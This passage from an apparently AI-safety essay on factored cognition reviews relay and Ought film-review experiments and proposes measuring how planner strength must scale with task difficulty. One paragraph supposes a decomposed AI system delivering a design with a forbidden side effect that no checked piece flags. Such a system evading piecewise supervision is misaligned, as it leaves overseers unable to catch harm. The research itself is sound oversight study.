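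Both sides treat the experiment as stronger evidence than it is. The players worked a combined 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. Most relays therefore stopped before they could show whether a longer chain would succeed. The players also had little practice. The organizers couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, and drew no firm conclusion.

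Another participant's account is more useful for locating the search. He got the most done when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the full problem. At other times he opened ten pages of notes with no next step and spent his whole turn reading. Whoever thought to ask for the prime test was acting as the planner and did need to understand the problem.

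### Judging film reviews from fragments

Ought (2020), a research organization that studied factored cognition, tested whether people can check an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each rated one step. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

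The experiment produced 2,722 judgments. These are the results with the settings that worked best for each version.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have been right about half the time. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and with two other settings the last version's accuracy fell to 59 and 55 percent. The judges could spot some bad arguments, but the data don't show that adding smaller claims helped.

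Some false claims survived because the evidence against them didn't fit into a short quotation. One such claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could reasonably believe the claim. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the remarks that showed this were spread over several paragraphs, so in Harth's terms this subproblem had no short solution.

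Longer arguments would need much more reliable judges. The trees of smaller claims had 4.2 steps on average, and judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, as we would expect if each sound step passed independently about 81 percent of the time. At that rate, a true claim with 100 steps would be accepted about once in a billion attempts. Ought hoped that larger trees would help by making each step simpler. The steps would have to become far simpler, or the system would need voting of the kind MAKER used, which works only when most judges are right about each step.

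The experts who built the arguments had read the whole review and knew the answer, so the experiment tested whether weak workers can check a division made by a strong planner. It did not test whether weak workers could have found the division themselves, which is the question that matters for the molecular machine.

### A test of planner strength

Christiano's request for an experiment can be turned into a measurement. Keep one weak worker model throughout and prepare versions of a task that increase in difficulty, d. For each version, try planners of increasing strength, s, and find the weakest one that is good enough:

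s*(d) = the smallest s for which the system succeeds in at least half of its runs at difficulty d

The investigator should measure strength independently of this task, for example by the planner's success on other problems when it works alone. The system may take more steps as the task gets harder, but the investigator should decide in advance how many to allow. With unlimited steps, any planner could succeed by having the workers try every possible design.

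If s* stays level while the number of steps grows, the search is spread across many modest steps, but if s* rises with difficulty, the hard part has moved to the planner. *Factored Cognition* discusses nearly the same question about HCH, which is whether the human's job stays feasible as problems get harder.

Longer versions of the six-part machine show what each result would look like. The last column assumes that the laboratory can build and test a million finished machines. Those tests supply about 20 of the bits needed to choose the standards.

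| Parts | Tries needed with a handbook | Tries needed if joints can be tested separately | Bits the planner must supply if only finished machines can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 1.0 million | 30 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 2.2 million | 90 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 4.6 million | 209 |

In the two middle columns, the work roughly doubles with the size of the machine, and the same weak planner is enough. In the last column, the planner needs seven times as much information for the largest machine as for the smallest.

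A rising s* could still mean two different things, so the investigator also has to change the answer many times, as with the lock's code, and record whether the planner's messages change with it. If they do, the planner is dictating the solution. If the messages describe how the task divides but contain little information about the answer, the planner is contributing the division and the workers are searching within it.

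A level s* wouldn't fully answer Yudkowsky either. A bureaucracy that runs a program none of its members understands could succeed with a weak planner and uninformative messages, and the test would count its search as safely spread out. One could test for this with a task whose highest-scoring design has a forbidden side effect that appears only when certain pieces are combined. If the system often delivers that design and no part objects, then checking the pieces was not enough to supervise the whole.

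### Experiments that come close

None of the experiments described so far tests planners of different strengths with a fixed worker on increasingly difficult tasks that nobody knows beforehand how to divide. AgentCARD varied the planner while keeping the worker fixed, but its five sets of tasks differ in kind and don't form a scale of difficulty. SwarmBench compared ten planners, but each could choose a different team of workers.

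Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game comes closest to raising only the difficulty. The same small model could make items that took more levels of crafting than any it had trained on, so the required planner strength did not rise over that range, as Christiano would hope. But the recipes served as a handbook, and so did the strategy included in the prompts for MAKER's million moves.

Both sides expect success with a handbook, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Wentworth already accepts that production lines work, and Yudkowsky's doubts are about inventions that have no handbook. Giving the planner a task with unfamiliar content doesn't guarantee that it lacks a handbook, because it may have learned a general method in training, such as working backwards from a list of ingredients, that divides new tasks as easily as old ones.

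There is little evidence from tasks without a handbook, and most of it suggests that the planner's job is hard. The Vlasov proof still needed a mathematician to decide where to split it, and Zenkner and colleagues' planner learned new ways to divide tasks only with heavy guidance from correct solutions.

A better test could use a simulated world with invented physical laws, so that no model has seen designs for it. In one series of trials, the researchers could add parts to the machine while keeping the joints independent. In a second, they could keep the number of parts fixed and make more of the joints affect one another. If s* rose only in the second series, the difficulty would come from the connections between pieces, as Wentworth expects, and not from the size of the design. No simulation can show how much chemists can learn about one joint of a real molecular machine before they have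 built the rest.
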